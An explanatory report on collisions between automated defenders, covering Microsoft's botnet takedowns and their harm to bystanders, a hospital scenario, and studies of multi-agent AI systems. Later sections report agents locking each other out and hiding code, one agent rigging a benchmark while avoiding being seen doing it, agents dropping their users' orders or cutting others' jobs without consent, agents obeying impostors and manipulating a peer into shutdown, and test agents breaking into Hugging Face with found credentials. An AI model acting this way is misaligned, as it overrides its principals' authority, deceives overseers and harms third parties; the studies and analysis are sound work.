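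When Microsoft seized 4,000 domains used by the Citadel malware, it took some that researchers had already sinkholed. abuse.ch, a Swiss project that tracks malware, said it had sinkholed more than 300 of them, and counted nearly 1,000 sinkholed by researchers overall, according to iTnews' *Microsoft defends sinkholing Citadel*. abuse.ch had been passing its records to the Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit that warns network owners about infections. After the seizure, Shadowserver could no longer warn them about several thousand infected computers.

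The people who depended on those warnings could easily have mistaken their loss for a drop in infections. On June 11, Jisc, which serves British universities, told its members that its reports of Citadel infections might drop in the coming weeks. Jisc's *citadel* (2013) explained that a lower count at a site might only mean that researchers could no longer see the infections.

Microsoft could have checked abuse.ch's registry of domains that researchers had already sinkholed, but it seized those domains anyway, according to Silicon UK's *Microsoft Angers Security Researchers With Boisterous Botnet Bust*. It had faced the same complaint in 2012, when it seized several hundred of abuse.ch's sinkholed domains in an operation against another botnet family, ZeuS (Computerworld New Zealand's *Oops. Microsoft takes down some researchers' servers along with Citadel botnet sites*). The Dutch security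 company Fox-IT called the 2012 operation "irresponsible" and said it had compromised investigations in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2012), a blog by the journalist Brian Krebs. Richard Boscovich, a lawyer in Microsoft's Digital Crimes Unit, defended the secrecy, saying that only people who needed to know could be told of the plan.

Secrecy helps prevent criminals from moving their servers before a seizure, but it does not explain the Citadel failure. Microsoft could have compared its list with the registry without telling anyone its plans.

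In reply to the criticism in 2013, Boscovich said that helping victims recover quickly was the first priority. He promised to share data from Microsoft's sinkhole with more researchers and to improve coordination in future operations. Two weeks after the seizure, Microsoft announced that it had freed at least 2 million computers. In one week its sinkhole had recorded nearly 1.3 million network addresses, or more than 1.9 million computers if different browsers and other programs at the same address were counted separately. These computers were contacting a server that the criminals did not control, but many would still have been infected. Some had probably been contacting a researcher's sinkhole before Microsoft took it over, so the operation did not free those computers from the criminals' control.

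abuse.ch called the operation "nothing more than a PR campaign", which goes too far. By its own figures, about 3,000 of the seized domains had not been in researchers' hands.

Microsoft also sent infected computers a new Citadel configuration file, which removed the malware's block on antivirus websites. The court order allowed this for computers anywhere in the world that contacted a control server in the United States. For control servers abroad, Microsoft relied on voluntary help from national response teams. Microsoft did not ask the computers' owners for permission, and Silicon UK noted that running code on their machines could be illegal in some countries. Claudio Guarnieri, a member of Shadowserver, advised Microsoft to notify the owners and not to execute code on their machines. He warned of "unmanageable chaos" if everyone acted as Microsoft had.

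### No-IP (2014)

The numeric address of a home internet connection often changes. A dynamic DNS service gives the connection a fixed name, called a hostname, that always leads to the current address. The Nevada company Vitalwerks offered such a service, called No-IP. People used it to reach security cameras and game servers at home, and criminals used it to communicate with computers they had infected.

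In *Microsoft takes on global cybercrime epidemic in tenth malware disruption*, Boscovich (2014) reported more than 7.4 million detections of two related malware families in twelve months. He wrote that when the malware used dynamic DNS providers, it used No-IP's domains 93% of the time. On June 19, Microsoft asked a federal court in Nevada for an order against No-IP without notifying the company. The judge granted the order a week later and gave Microsoft control of 23 No-IP domains. Microsoft was supposed to block the malicious hostnames and let all other traffic through.

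The seizure took effect on June 30. No-IP says it first heard of Microsoft's concerns at seven that morning, when someone delivered the court order to its chief executive at his family home, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2014). Microsoft's servers could not handle the traffic, and millions of legitimate hostnames stopped working. The two companies' accounts differ on several points:

| Question | Microsoft | No-IP |
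|---|---|---|
| How many hostnames were malicious? | More than 18,400 | About 2,000 of those were still active |
| Who lost service? | "A number of" customers | 1.8 million customers with nearly 5 million hostnames |
| What went wrong? | A technical error | Microsoft had misconfigured its servers, which failed to answer billions of daily queries |
| Could No-IP have dealt with the abuse? | It had failed to do enough despite numerous public reports | A quick email or call to its abuse team would have removed the hostnames |
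| When did service return? | July 1, by its first announcement | Within a day of getting the domains back on July 2 and 3 |

No-IP's figures for customers and for the restoration of service come from No-IP's *Details on Microsoft Takeover* (2014), which also puts Microsoft's list of abusive hostnames at 22,000. On the day after the seizure, No-IP's estimate was 4 million hostnames offline. At that number, Microsoft had cut off about 2,000 hostnames for each active malicious one:

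4,000,000 ÷ 2,000 = 2,000

With Microsoft's count of malicious hostnames, the ratio is still about 217 to one. Neither ratio measures the danger well, because criminals can control thousands of computers through one hostname.

No-IP (2014) later named some of the affected customers. Steve Smith, a student, had just published a mobile game that depended on the service, and frustrated players gave it bad reviews. Jim Kippling lost access to the cameras he used to check on his aging father. Neither man had any connection with the malware or could have repaired the fault.

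The companies settled on July 9. Microsoft accepted that Vitalwerks was not knowingly involved with the malware and expressed regret for the outage. According to the joint statement, Microsoft had found malware that No-IP's own checks had missed, and No-IP took "immediate corrective action" once it saw the evidence. That supports No-IP's claim that a call would have worked, though its existing checks were not enough. Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of CrowdStrike, had also told Krebs that No-IP was always very responsive to researchers and police. The statement offers the customers no compensation.

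Microsoft had carried out a similar seizure in 2012 with better results for ordinary users. It worked with Nominum, a DNS specialist, to take over 3322.org, a Chinese dynamic DNS service known for ignoring complaints. Nominum's involvement let Microsoft block the malicious names without interrupting regular users, according to CircleID's *Nitol and 3322.org Takedown by Microsoft* (2012). Bambenek, in *Takedowns Case studies and what we all could be doing better*, faults the No-IP operation for taking over someone else's infrastructure "without ability to manage it". He also found no cooperation with outside organizations and no apparent assessment of the risk to bystanders.

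### TrickBot (2020)

Criminals often used the TrickBot botnet to spread ransomware, which locks victims' files until they pay. On September 22, 2020, and again on October 1, someone sent TrickBot's infected machines a new configuration file. It gave the control server's address as 127.0.0.1, which every computer uses to refer to itself, so the machines stopped contacting the criminals. Someone also added millions of fake victim records to the botnet's database, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2020).

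On October 9, *The Washington Post*, citing four anonymous US officials, attributed the action to US Cyber Command, a branch of the Defense Department. The officials did not expect the action to dismantle TrickBot permanently but hoped it would distract the operators for a while, according to the report as quoted in Schneier on Security's *US Cyber Command and Microsoft Are Both Disrupting TrickBot* (2020).

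Microsoft was preparing its own operation with several security and network companies. On October 6 it argued in a US court that TrickBot's developers had violated its copyright by disguising their programs as parts of Windows. Six days later, Microsoft and a financial industry group, FS-ISAC, used the resulting order to disconnect control servers at 19 addresses, according to Dark Reading's *Trickbot Tenacity Shows Infrastructure Resistant to Takedowns*.

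The best public evidence on coordination comes from Winterford (2020), in the security newsletter *Srsly Risky Biz*. He reports that in late September, private analysts planning to take down TrickBot were surprised to find that somebody had already acted. Cyber Command had evidently not told them, although senior people at Microsoft and in the government may still have been in touch. Winterford could not establish Cyber Command's legal authority, but he thought its powers to protect elections were the most obvious basis, since the presidential election was a few weeks away.

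None of the researchers reported losing data or sinkholes because of Cyber Command's action, although others had reported losing them to Microsoft in the Citadel case. Cyber Command's action may have prompted TrickBot's operators to prepare for Microsoft's, or it may have weakened them before Microsoft acted. Both effects are plausible, and there is no way to separate them using the public record.

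Neither operation stopped TrickBot for long:

- By October 10, two days before Microsoft's action, Alex Holden of Hold Security said the operators' ransomware business was "pretty much back in full swing". They still had data stolen from more than 2.7 million systems.
- Within 48 hours of the Microsoft-led takedown, the security firm Intel 471 saw patched versions of TrickBot, according to Computer Weekly's *Resilient Trickbot down but not yet knocked out*.
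- By October 18, Microsoft and its partners had disabled 120 of the 128 servers they had identified, including 58 of the 59 that the criminals had tried to add.
- In the eleven months after the takedown, Ladutska, Trafimchuk and colleagues (2021) of Check Point counted more than 140,000 victims. TrickBot was the most common malware family in May, June and September 2021.

Intel 471 concluded that TrickBot had resumed normal operations despite both efforts (SecurityWeek). Microsoft's figure of 94% of servers disabled is consistent with this, because the criminals needed only some working servers and had built in backup channels. Microsoft also had the narrower goal of disrupting TrickBot around the election. It said in *An update on disruption of Trickbot* (2020) that the operators were spending their time on new servers instead of fresh attacks. A few weeks of disruption could count as a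 success against that goal, although nobody knows what the criminals would otherwise have done in those weeks.

Microsoft handled bystanders more carefully when it disrupted TrickBot than it had in 2014. Some of TrickBot's servers were ordinary routers that the criminals had hijacked, and shutting those down could have disconnected their owners from the internet. Microsoft worked with the internet providers, which had to clean the routers while keeping legitimate traffic running. Good contacts also sped up the work. One hosting provider disabled a server less than six minutes after Microsoft notified it.

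### Missing authority and missing contact

The table sets out what each party had and lacked.

| Case | Authority | Who had no notice | Who repaired the damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welchia | None | Every owner | Each network's own staff and contractors |
| Citadel | US court order, with voluntary help abroad | Researchers and the owners of infected machines | Microsoft, by offering researchers its data |
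| No-IP | US court order | No-IP and its customers | No-IP, once Microsoft returned the domains |
| TrickBot | Unknown for Cyber Command, US court order for Microsoft | Analysts planning their own takedown | No reported damage to other defenders |

Welchia is the only one of the four cases in which the main failure was a lack of authority. Its author also had no contact with the network owners, who could have warned that their networks could not handle the worm's traffic.

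Microsoft had a judge's permission in both the Citadel and No-IP cases. The No-IP judge had heard only Microsoft's side, so No-IP could not tell the court how much traffic the domains carried or offer to remove the malicious hostnames voluntarily. Such one-sided hearings make sense when the other party might be helping the criminals. Microsoft suspected No-IP of deliberately ignoring the abuse, but by the time it accepted that this was wrong, No-IP's customers had already lost service.

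Better contact would have prevented almost all of the Citadel dispute, because Microsoft could have left the researchers' domains alone and still taken the rest. The registry made contact possible, but Microsoft was not obliged to use it. The hospital's register of orders in force could be ignored in the same way if the hospital's control software did not enforce it.

A technical failure also harmed No-IP's customers, and neither permission nor notice would have prevented it. The customers would still have gone offline if No-IP had agreed to the seizure and Microsoft had used the same servers. CrowdStrike's July 2024 outage was a similar technical failure, and it happened even though the company had contracts with its customers.

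A takedown can harm third parties if the criminals retaliate. Dittrich (2015), in *Taking Down Botnets*, describes how the operator of the Mariposa botnet regained control after a takedown and used more than a million PCs to flood the website of Defence Intelligence, one of the companies involved. The flood also knocked out a university and several government agencies in Ottawa that used the same internet provider as the company. Defenders planning a takedown therefore need to consider who else uses their network, as well as who else has the same target.

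Dittrich asks for outside review before and after each takedown, and for rules on deconfliction, in which parties exchange plans so that their actions do not interfere. He also wants governments, not companies, to carry out the most aggressive actions. The TrickBot case complicates that last proposal, because the government agency's action was the one whose legal basis remained unclear.

### Successes that attract less attention

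These cases overrepresent failures, as do incident reports about AI agents. Boscovich counted the No-IP seizure as Microsoft's tenth malware disruption. At least three of the ten, those against ZeuS, Citadel and No-IP, drew public complaints from other defenders or bystanders. The actual failure rate could be lower or higher than three in ten, because some complaints may be exaggerated and some damage may have gone unnoticed. Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008* lists further operations up to May 2026.

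Microsoft appears in three of the four cases partly because it works through civil courts, which leave a public record. A company that quietly blocks a domain leaves no such record, and a military command usually keeps its operations secret.

Some later operations were better coordinated. When Microsoft acted against the Necurs botnet in 2020, its court order exempted domains belonging to legitimate security researchers. The order also named Shadowserver, whose reports Microsoft had interrupted in 2013, among the partners allowed to register Necurs domains for analysis, according to Shadowserver's *Has the Sun Set on the Necurs Botnet*. In March 2026, police from six countries and a group of companies worked through Europol against Tycoon 2FA, a service for stealing logins. Shadowserver then sent national response teams a special report on the service's domains (Shadowserver's *Tycoon 2FA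 Phishing-as-a-Service Disruption* (2026)). Both accounts come from Shadowserver, which took part in the operations and so had little reason to emphasize mistakes.

A well-coordinated clean-up can still be incomplete. Bambenek says the campaign against the Conficker worm involved massive international cooperation and ended the criminals' control of the botnet, but about 600,000 machines were still infected when he reviewed the campaign.

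Smaller incidents are even less likely to become public. If two contractors undo each other's work on a client's server, neither has much reason to report it publicly, and the client may blame the resulting outage on an ordinary fault.

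## Simulations and experiments with several agents on one system

Experimenters can stage a collision between agents many times and change one rule at a time. This isn't possible with a real event like the Citadel seizure, so nobody can test whether better contact would have saved the researchers' domains. The simplest staged collision doesn't need a language model.

### Two rules that undo each other

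The security provider gives its agent a rule to isolate any server that restarts three times within ten minutes, because repeated restarts can be a sign of an attack. The hospital gives its own agent a rule to restart and reconnect any server it cannot reach. One night an update restarts the medication server at 1:54, 1:57 and 2:00. From then on, each agent acts one minute after the other does.

| Time | No hold | Thirty-minute hold |
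|---|---|---|
| 2:01 | Provider's agent isolates the server | Provider's agent isolates the server and records a hold until 2:31 |
| 2:02 | Hospital's agent restarts and reconnects it | Hospital's agent finds the hold, leaves the server alone and alerts the duty manager |
| 2:03 | Provider's agent isolates it again | Server stays isolated |
| 2:10 | Hospital's agent restarts it for the fifth time | Server stays isolated |
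| 2:31 | The loop is still running | The hold ends, with no restarts in the past ten minutes |

Without a hold, each cycle takes two minutes, so the server restarts five times every ten minutes. The provider's rule requires only three restarts, so each repair by the hospital's agent counts toward the next isolation. By 6:00 the hospital's agent would have restarted the server 120 times.

The loop continues only if the agents act quickly. Three restarts *P* minutes apart span 2*P* minutes, so they fit into ten minutes only if *P* is five or less. If each agent waited three minutes instead of one, the restarts would be six minutes apart and the loop would end by itself at 2:12. Two human administrators following the same rules might work together for years without noticing the conflict.

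A hold is a temporary order to leave a machine in its current state. Ten minutes would be enough to clear the restart count, and the other twenty give the duty manager time to find out what happened. If someone restarts the server after 2:31, the provider's agent counts one restart and does nothing. The server does not reconnect when the hold ends, because the hospital's permissions table leaves that decision to a person.

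Both agents have to obey the hold. If the hospital's agent ignores it at 2:02, the loop runs as before. To avoid relying on the agents, the hospital can have its control software reject any command that conflicts with a hold in its register of orders in force. The software must also check who is placing a hold, because an intruder who could place one could keep the defenders out. Even a genuine hold has a drawback, since a mistaken isolation now lasts at least until someone answers the telephone.

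### Automated defenders with a common goal

Researchers have mostly studied automated defenders in simulators. One widely used simulator comes from CAGE Challenge 4, a competition organized by the Technical Cooperation Program, a defence research partnership. Five defenders each guard part of a network, which includes a headquarters, two deployed military networks and a contractor's network where the attacker starts. Simulated users work on the machines and sometimes let the attacker in by falling for a phishing message. The defenders can inspect machines, remove malicious programs, restore a machine from a clean copy, set up decoys and block traffic. They share one score, which falls when users cannot work, so a score closer to zero is better.

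*Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders* (Castro, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) compared language models with defenders that had learned by trial and error in the simulator. Across several kinds of attacker, a team of five trained defenders scored an average of −493. A team of five agents running on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, averaged −2,547.2 and took about 104 times as long. Each test lasted only two episodes of 500 steps, and the researchers deliberately withheld the scoring rules from the language models. Current models would probably do much better, so the gap is a poor guide to what a provider's agent could do today.

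The communication errors are more relevant to the hospital. Each defender could send the others one byte per step. Castro and colleagues used five bits to mark the networks that suspicious activity came from, two for the severity of any break-in, and one for whether the sender was busy. In a team of one language model and four trained defenders, the language model sometimes attributed a message to the wrong sender. In early tests, it also thought the command "Remove" disconnected a machine, when the command actually deletes malicious processes. The provider and the hospital could misunderstand `contain` in the same way.

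A message can also be lost, because the simulator discards any order that reaches a defender still busy with an earlier one (Rice, Park and Kwasinski, 2026, *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*). The sender gets no error message, and the team still loses a point if the discarded order was to restore a machine. Rice and colleagues also reran the two trained teams that other researchers use for comparison. KEEP scored −191.34 and H-MARL Expert scored −131.34, close to their published results. (The −493 above came from a retrained version of KEEP against other attackers, so it is not comparable.)

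To measure the effect, they added a supervisor program that ordered defenders to restore compromised machines. They tested it against an aggressive attacker:

| Team | Orders carried out when sent at once | Orders carried out when the supervisor waited for an idle defender | Improvement in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| KEEP | 60.5% | 99.0% | 172.7 points |
| H-MARL Expert | 35.8% | 98.9% | 316.3 points |

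Part of the loss arose because the supervisor waited at least 32 steps after each order before sending the same defender another one, even if the simulator had discarded the first. A duty manager who believes an order has taken effect would also wait. Against the standard attacker, waiting improved the scores by only 25.3 and 27.6 points, and much of that gain came from avoiding the penalty for discarded orders.

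The discarded orders are a peculiarity of this simulator, but a real product that drops commands without reporting an error would create the same problem. If the duty manager orders the provider's agent to lift an isolation while the agent is copying memory, the agent should either queue the order or openly refuse it.

Defending agents can learn their own signals if they train together. *Learning to Communicate in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Contractor, Li and Al Mallah, 2025) reports that agents able to send each other a single bit had an average score of −26.4 on a larger simulated network, compared with −43.4 for agents trained by a rival method that needs information about the whole network. In the simplest tests, the signalling agents had no clear advantage and developed no consistent code. Where the signals helped, their meaning came from joint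 training. A provider's agent and a vendor's agent that trained separately would have no shared code, so their makers would have to define the messages in advance.

Another design gives one agent the final decision. Cheah, Stone and colleagues, in *Towards autonomous cyber-defence*, simulated a convoy of military trucks whose navigation system an attacker was feeding false positions. Low-level agents propose actions such as blocking messages or resetting the navigation unit, and a higher-level agent chooses among them. The researchers decided against a team of equal agents because each would have learned what the others knew one time step late, possibly after one of them had already taken a harmful action. The hospital's control software could be the higher-level agent for the medication server, but the provider and the vendor would have to accept its decisions.

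The defenders in all these simulations share one owner and one goal. A CAGE defender gains nothing by undoing another's work, because both lose the same points. The hospital's three agents have different tasks, so one can succeed at another's expense.

The field has mostly left this problem out of its scope. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes autonomous cyber defence as operating within a single organization. A NATO research group did hope that agents from different nations would work together. Its design, *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA) Reference Architecture Release 2.0* (Kott, Théron and colleagues, 2019), allows an agent to take destructive actions only on the computer where it resides. That limit would not help the hospital, whose three agents all change the same computer.

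### Three agents with incompatible orders

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) describes an experiment in which agents had conflicting orders. Three copies of one Claude model each ran on a separate virtual machine, and a fourth machine held a program written in Python. Anthropic told each agent to convert that program to a different programming language, and did not tell it about the other two agents. Each episode lasted four hours, and Anthropic ran 120 episodes per model.

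The orders were incompatible, since the program could end up in only one language. All the models quickly treated the other agents' changes as deliberate obstruction. They stopped one another's programs, cut off one another's access and disguised some of their own software. Anthropic sorted the endings into four groups:

| Ending | What happened | An equivalent at the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Force | One agent locked the others out | Provider's agent disables the hospital agent's account |
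| Passivity | All agents but one gave up | Hospital's agent stops trying to reconnect the server |
| Truce | All the agents agreed on a way to end the conflict | Both agents leave the server as it is and call the duty manager |
| Not settled | The conflict was still going after four hours | The isolate-and-restart loop |

With Mythos 5, 98% of runs (about 118 of 120) ended in a truce. With two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs ended by force or never settled. In many of the truces, the agents removed their malicious code, explained the conflict in a file or a commit message, and asked for a human to intervene. One agent running on Opus 4.8 wrote that its peers had "behaved with integrity" and that it had behaved badly.

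The 98% figure covers only how the runs ended. Anthropic found that its Mythos-class models often locked the other agents out before resolving the conflict productively. In some runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, the agents reversed the lockout and agreed on a truce. More capable models can take forceful action sooner, so capability alone does not make an agent cooperative.

Most runs with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models settled within two hours. That is acceptable for a software project but could be too slow for an incident like the one on the medication server, which lasted 21 minutes.

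The experiment is the closest published match to the hospital's situation, because each agent had a separate order and nobody had put one in charge. But all three agents were copies of the same Claude model. Two copies of Mythos 5 may agree easily because they reason alike, and the 98% does not show how either would deal with another company's agent. At least some of the agents also had full administrative control over the shared machine. A hospital could prevent some of the lockouts by not letting outside agents disable accounts, whichever models its contractors use.

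Similarity between agents can also make matters worse. In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents managed jobs on a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They sent so many automatic requests that in one run the system accepted only 117 of 2.4 million. If the provider's and the vendor's agents run on the same model, they might respond to an overloaded server in the same way at the same time.

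Even agents that can talk to each other may fail to combine what they know. Anthropic gave each agent in a group of four some of the facts needed to choose between two options. The facts given to all four agents pointed to the wrong option. Groups running on Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups running on other models 17% to 36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was almost always right. Knowledge at the hospital is divided in the same way. The provider's agent knows about the intruder, the hospital's agent knows which wards have orders waiting, and the vendor's agent knows which flaw needs a patch.

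### When agents settle by giving up their users' orders

In several runs with Mythos 5, the agents agreed to compare the speed of their versions of the program and let the winner keep it. The agent working in the language Rust looked for tests that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and its reasoning included a reminder to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". The agents working in Go and TypeScript lost, accepted the result and abandoned their users' instructions.

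At least two of the three users were going to be disappointed whatever the agents did. The tournament did much less damage than the sabotage and could produce a fast program. But no user had authorized an agent to let a contest decide the task, and two users lost a decision they might have wanted to dispute. Under agency law, a person who made such a deal would probably have lacked actual authority. A truce in Anthropic's count is therefore good for the shared machine, but not necessarily for the users who gave the orders.

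The same could happen on the medication server. The hospital's agent might agree to leave the wards disconnected overnight if the provider's agent promises to restore them before the day shift. That might be a good plan, but the hospital's agent has no right to give up a night of medication orders. The two companies could instruct their agents that they may pause a task to avoid a conflict, but may not abandon it or bargain over it without their principal's approval. A hold fits this rule because it pauses the dispute for thirty minutes and leaves the decision to a person.

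This arrangement depends on a person answering with a decision. If nobody did, the agents would go from one hold to the next, and the server would stay in whatever state the first agent had chosen. The companies therefore need to agree beforehand which state is safer for each machine.

### What a named safety lead changed

Agents with the same goal can still neglect a danger if each is responsible for only part of the work. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model. In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The agents knew of two goals: to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and to keep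 the average cost to $1,000 or less.

The goals conflict. The test had 100 patients, of whom 28 had sepsis, so the program had to catch at least 27. Even with no unnecessary treatment, the average cost would be:

(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) ÷ 100 = $1,445

The agents therefore had to choose between safety and cost, and teams usually chose less safety than a single agent did. With Mythos Preview, the team's sepsis detection rate was about 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only about 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, where the agents built a news recommender and had to limit misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A hospital therefore can't predict how a team will behave from a test of one agent or from a team's result on another task.

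Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap on the sepsis task to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each member of a group to leave a problem to someone else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program. When they did find that it missed patients, they were less likely to try to fix it. Averaged over the models, a single agent scored 24.1 points higher than a team. After the researchers accounted for whether agents had tested the program, discovered harm and attempted a fix, the difference fell to 3.9 points. Those behaviours thus explain about 84% of the gap:

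(24.1 − 3.9) ÷ 24.1 ≈ 0.84

This is a statistical association, and another Claude model judged the behaviours from the transcripts. On the recommender task, the same behaviours explained the gap less well.

The researchers then tried to close the gap. Reviewing each programmer's work did not reliably help, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems, and neither did telling every programmer to take responsibility for the whole system. The most useful single change on the sepsis task was to name one programmer as safety lead, responsible for the finished program and allowed to change any file. Teams with a lead scored on average 26.4 points higher than ordinary teams. Adding a written safety specification from the manager raised the improvement to 31.8 points. This combination was also the most reliable remedy on the recommender task, although it closed only part of the gap with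 Opus 4.6.

The safety lead could repair anyone's work because all nine agents belonged to one team. At the hospital, the provider's agent has no right to change the vendor's patch, and the vendor's agent has no right to reconnect the server. The hospital could name its duty manager, or an agent acting for that manager, as safety lead for the medication server, but the lead would have authority only if the provider's and vendor's contracts required their agents to obey the lead.

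Giving every agent wider powers would be a poor substitute. Srinivasan and colleagues accept that it is often sensible for an agent to stay within its assigned task. A hospital, for example, would not want a vendor's agent to change security settings because something looked wrong. Contracts may worsen diffusion of responsibility between organizations, since each contract gives an agent a reason to treat the rest of the system as someone else's concern. The study did not test this, and it used only Claude models.

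### One agent for each user

Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, came closer to separate ownership by giving each simulated user an agent. They compared a coordinator that served all the users, a team whose agents could exchange messages, and a silent team whose agents could not. They used 77 scenarios and up to five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba. The users competed for a shared resource, but their requests left room for compromise.

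The table gives results for Anthropic's Opus 5. The scores for the computing budget and the release queue are percentages of the best possible result. The clinic scores are the percentage of urgent patients who got an appointment in time without another patient permanently losing theirs.

| Shared resource | Coordinator | Team with messages | A change that helped the team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overnight computing budget | 64% | 30% | A lead agent that directs the others |
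| Queue for releasing software | 92% | 81% | A lead, a known order of priority and an early decision about what to drop: 97% |
| Fully booked clinic | 84.3% | 70.5% | Clearer booking instructions: 95.3% |

As teams in the computing task grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10% with Anthropic's Sonnet 5 and from 82% to 25% with OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol.

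Models also differed in how often they interfered with other users' work. Agents running on the OpenAI and Alibaba models stopped or cut back other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per episode, compared with 0.59 times for Sonnet 5 and zero for Opus 5. Episodes with such interference usually had better results for the group than other episodes of the same scenario. The agents may have been right about which jobs mattered most, but they had no permission to interfere with other users' jobs. A hospital could be tempted to excuse an outside agent's unauthorized action because it happened to work.

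A Claude model judged whether the other users had consented, and the researchers did not check its judgments against human ones. They also tested one model at a time, so the study does not cover what happens when an agent that never interferes shares a system with one that often does. This could favour the user whose agent interferes more.

The fourth setting, in which personal assistants arranged a group meal or trip, resembles the missing message at 2:10. One user made a request, such as ordering only a side dish. In 94% to 99% of the completed team episodes, the request had gone to the agent that placed the final order, but that agent had the message in its working context in only 47% to 67% of cases. It honoured the request 56% to 68% of the time when the message was in its context, compared with 19% to 36% when it was not.

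Paliskara and colleagues reran failed episodes with different remedies. With Opus 5, 45.5% of episodes succeeded when simply run again, and 47.4% succeeded when only a lead agent could place the order. The rate rose to 73.1% when a check in the ordering software blocked the order until the agent had read its messages. The same check raised Sonnet 5's rate from 30.3% to 62.3%.

The hospital could adopt this check without changing anyone's agent. At 2:16, its control software could block the server's reconnection until the hospital's agent had opened every pending notice about the server. Because the check is part of the shared software, it should work with any developer's agent, although the researchers tested it only with Claude models. An agent may read a notice and not follow it, so the software would still need to enforce the hold.

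In the clinic, teams running on Opus 5 did better without messaging than with it, 81.0% against 69.5% in the episodes that both kinds of team completed. The agents without messaging could still read and write shared notes on each patient. This result is consistent with keeping a register of orders on the server, where every agent will look, instead of relying on the agents to message one another.

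One coordinator for everyone is often the best arrangement in these experiments, but it is rarely available to separate companies. The provider would have to show the coordinator its methods for detecting attacks, and the vendor would have to share its unreleased patches. Someone would also have to accept liability for the coordinator's mistakes. With a lead for one server, each company would have to disclose only the actions it plans to take there.

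### Orders from people who do not own the agent

Unlike the studies described so far, *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) examined how agents responded to instructions from people with no authority to give them. For two weeks in February 2026, twenty researchers tried to manipulate agents that had email accounts, a chat service and broad control over their own virtual machines. Four of the agents ran on Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and two on Claude Opus 4.6.

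The agents complied with most requests from people who did not own them. One handed over a list of 124 emails after a researcher claimed to be in a hurry. Another researcher changed his display name to that of an agent's owner. The agent compared account numbers and refused him in the original channel, but it accepted the name in a new private channel. It then deleted its own memory and configuration files and gave him administrative access. Signed credentials would expose an intruder who tried this at the hospital, provided the agent or the control software checks them every time.

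Agents also acted against each other when a stranger told them to. A researcher persuaded one agent to adopt a set of written rules that the researcher could edit later, then added a day on which the agent should get other agents to shut down. The agent at first refused about half of these instructions, but complied after the researcher reworded them. It sent another agent manipulative emails to get that agent to shut down.

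Shapira and colleagues also told two agents to answer each other's messages, and the resulting loop lasted about an hour before the agents stopped it themselves. In another test, an agent set up two background programs with no stopping condition. If the provider's agent left such a program on the medication server, the program could keep isolating the server after the hospital revoked the agent's credential.

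Some agents did stay within their authority. One shared a disk with its mail server and could have edited stored emails directly. A researcher argued that this access must exist for a reason, but the agent refused to use it and continued to use only the approved interface.

The researchers were looking for failures and did not estimate how often they occur. They also ignored the software's security advice against letting several people use one agent. Although the study included two makers' models, the message loop and the emails about shutting down involved the same two agents, both of which ran on Kimi K2.5 on one researcher's chat server. The case studies show that agents can obey the wrong person, but contain little about conflicts between agents from different makers.

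### A joint rehearsal

None of these experiments tested agents from different makers competing for one server under separate contracts. The hospital could commission such a test. It would copy the medication server without patient data, and the provider and the vendor would connect the same agents they use in production. The three organizations could then run the isolate-and-restart case with and without the hold, send an order while an agent is busy, and leave a notice unread.

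A few successful runs would prove little, because agents with language models can act differently each time. If a collision occurs with probability *p* in each run, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a collision that happens in one run out of ten, twenty runs would miss it about 12% of the time:

0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12

The hospital would need 59 runs to have a 95% chance of catching a collision that happens in one run in twenty. It would also have to repeat the test whenever the provider or the vendor changed its agent's model.

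## AI agents that entered outside systems in 2026

In July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, found an intruder in its production systems. The intruder turned out to be a group of AI agents that OpenAI was testing. Over the next three months, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed more cases in which agents under test had acted on outside systems without permission.

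None of the hosts had agreed to let these agents in, so the cases are weak evidence of how often an invited agent, such as the security provider's agent at the hospital, exceeds its authority. They are better evidence of how operators discover what their agents have done and how long the operators take to tell the host.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. According to the technical report OpenAI published in August, the agents were allowed to attack their assigned targets in a closed test environment and to install software packages through an internal server running Artifactory, but not to reach the internet. OpenAI had turned off the safeguards that keep its released models from hacking because it wanted to measure what the models could do without them.

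Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the experts who built ExploitGym suspected some of its tasks had no solution, and that OpenAI's models came to the same view, which apparently led them to cheat. The agents guessed that Hugging Face might have the answers. Between July 10 and 13, they used Hugging Face users' login credentials they had found online, ran code on 41 of the company's production workers (programs that process datasets) and downloaded four private code repositories.

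The two companies needed several more days to find out that they were investigating the same event:

- **July 16:** Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent system had broken in. It did not know which model the agents used. It had already reported the break-in to law enforcement.
- **July 17:** OpenAI, which was a Hugging Face customer, asked whether the break-in had affected its data.
- **July 19:** A monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its own research systems. OpenAI saw no connection with Hugging Face.
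- **July 20:** OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and contacted the company about them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials because its intruder had taken them.
- **July 21:** OpenAI announced that its models were responsible.

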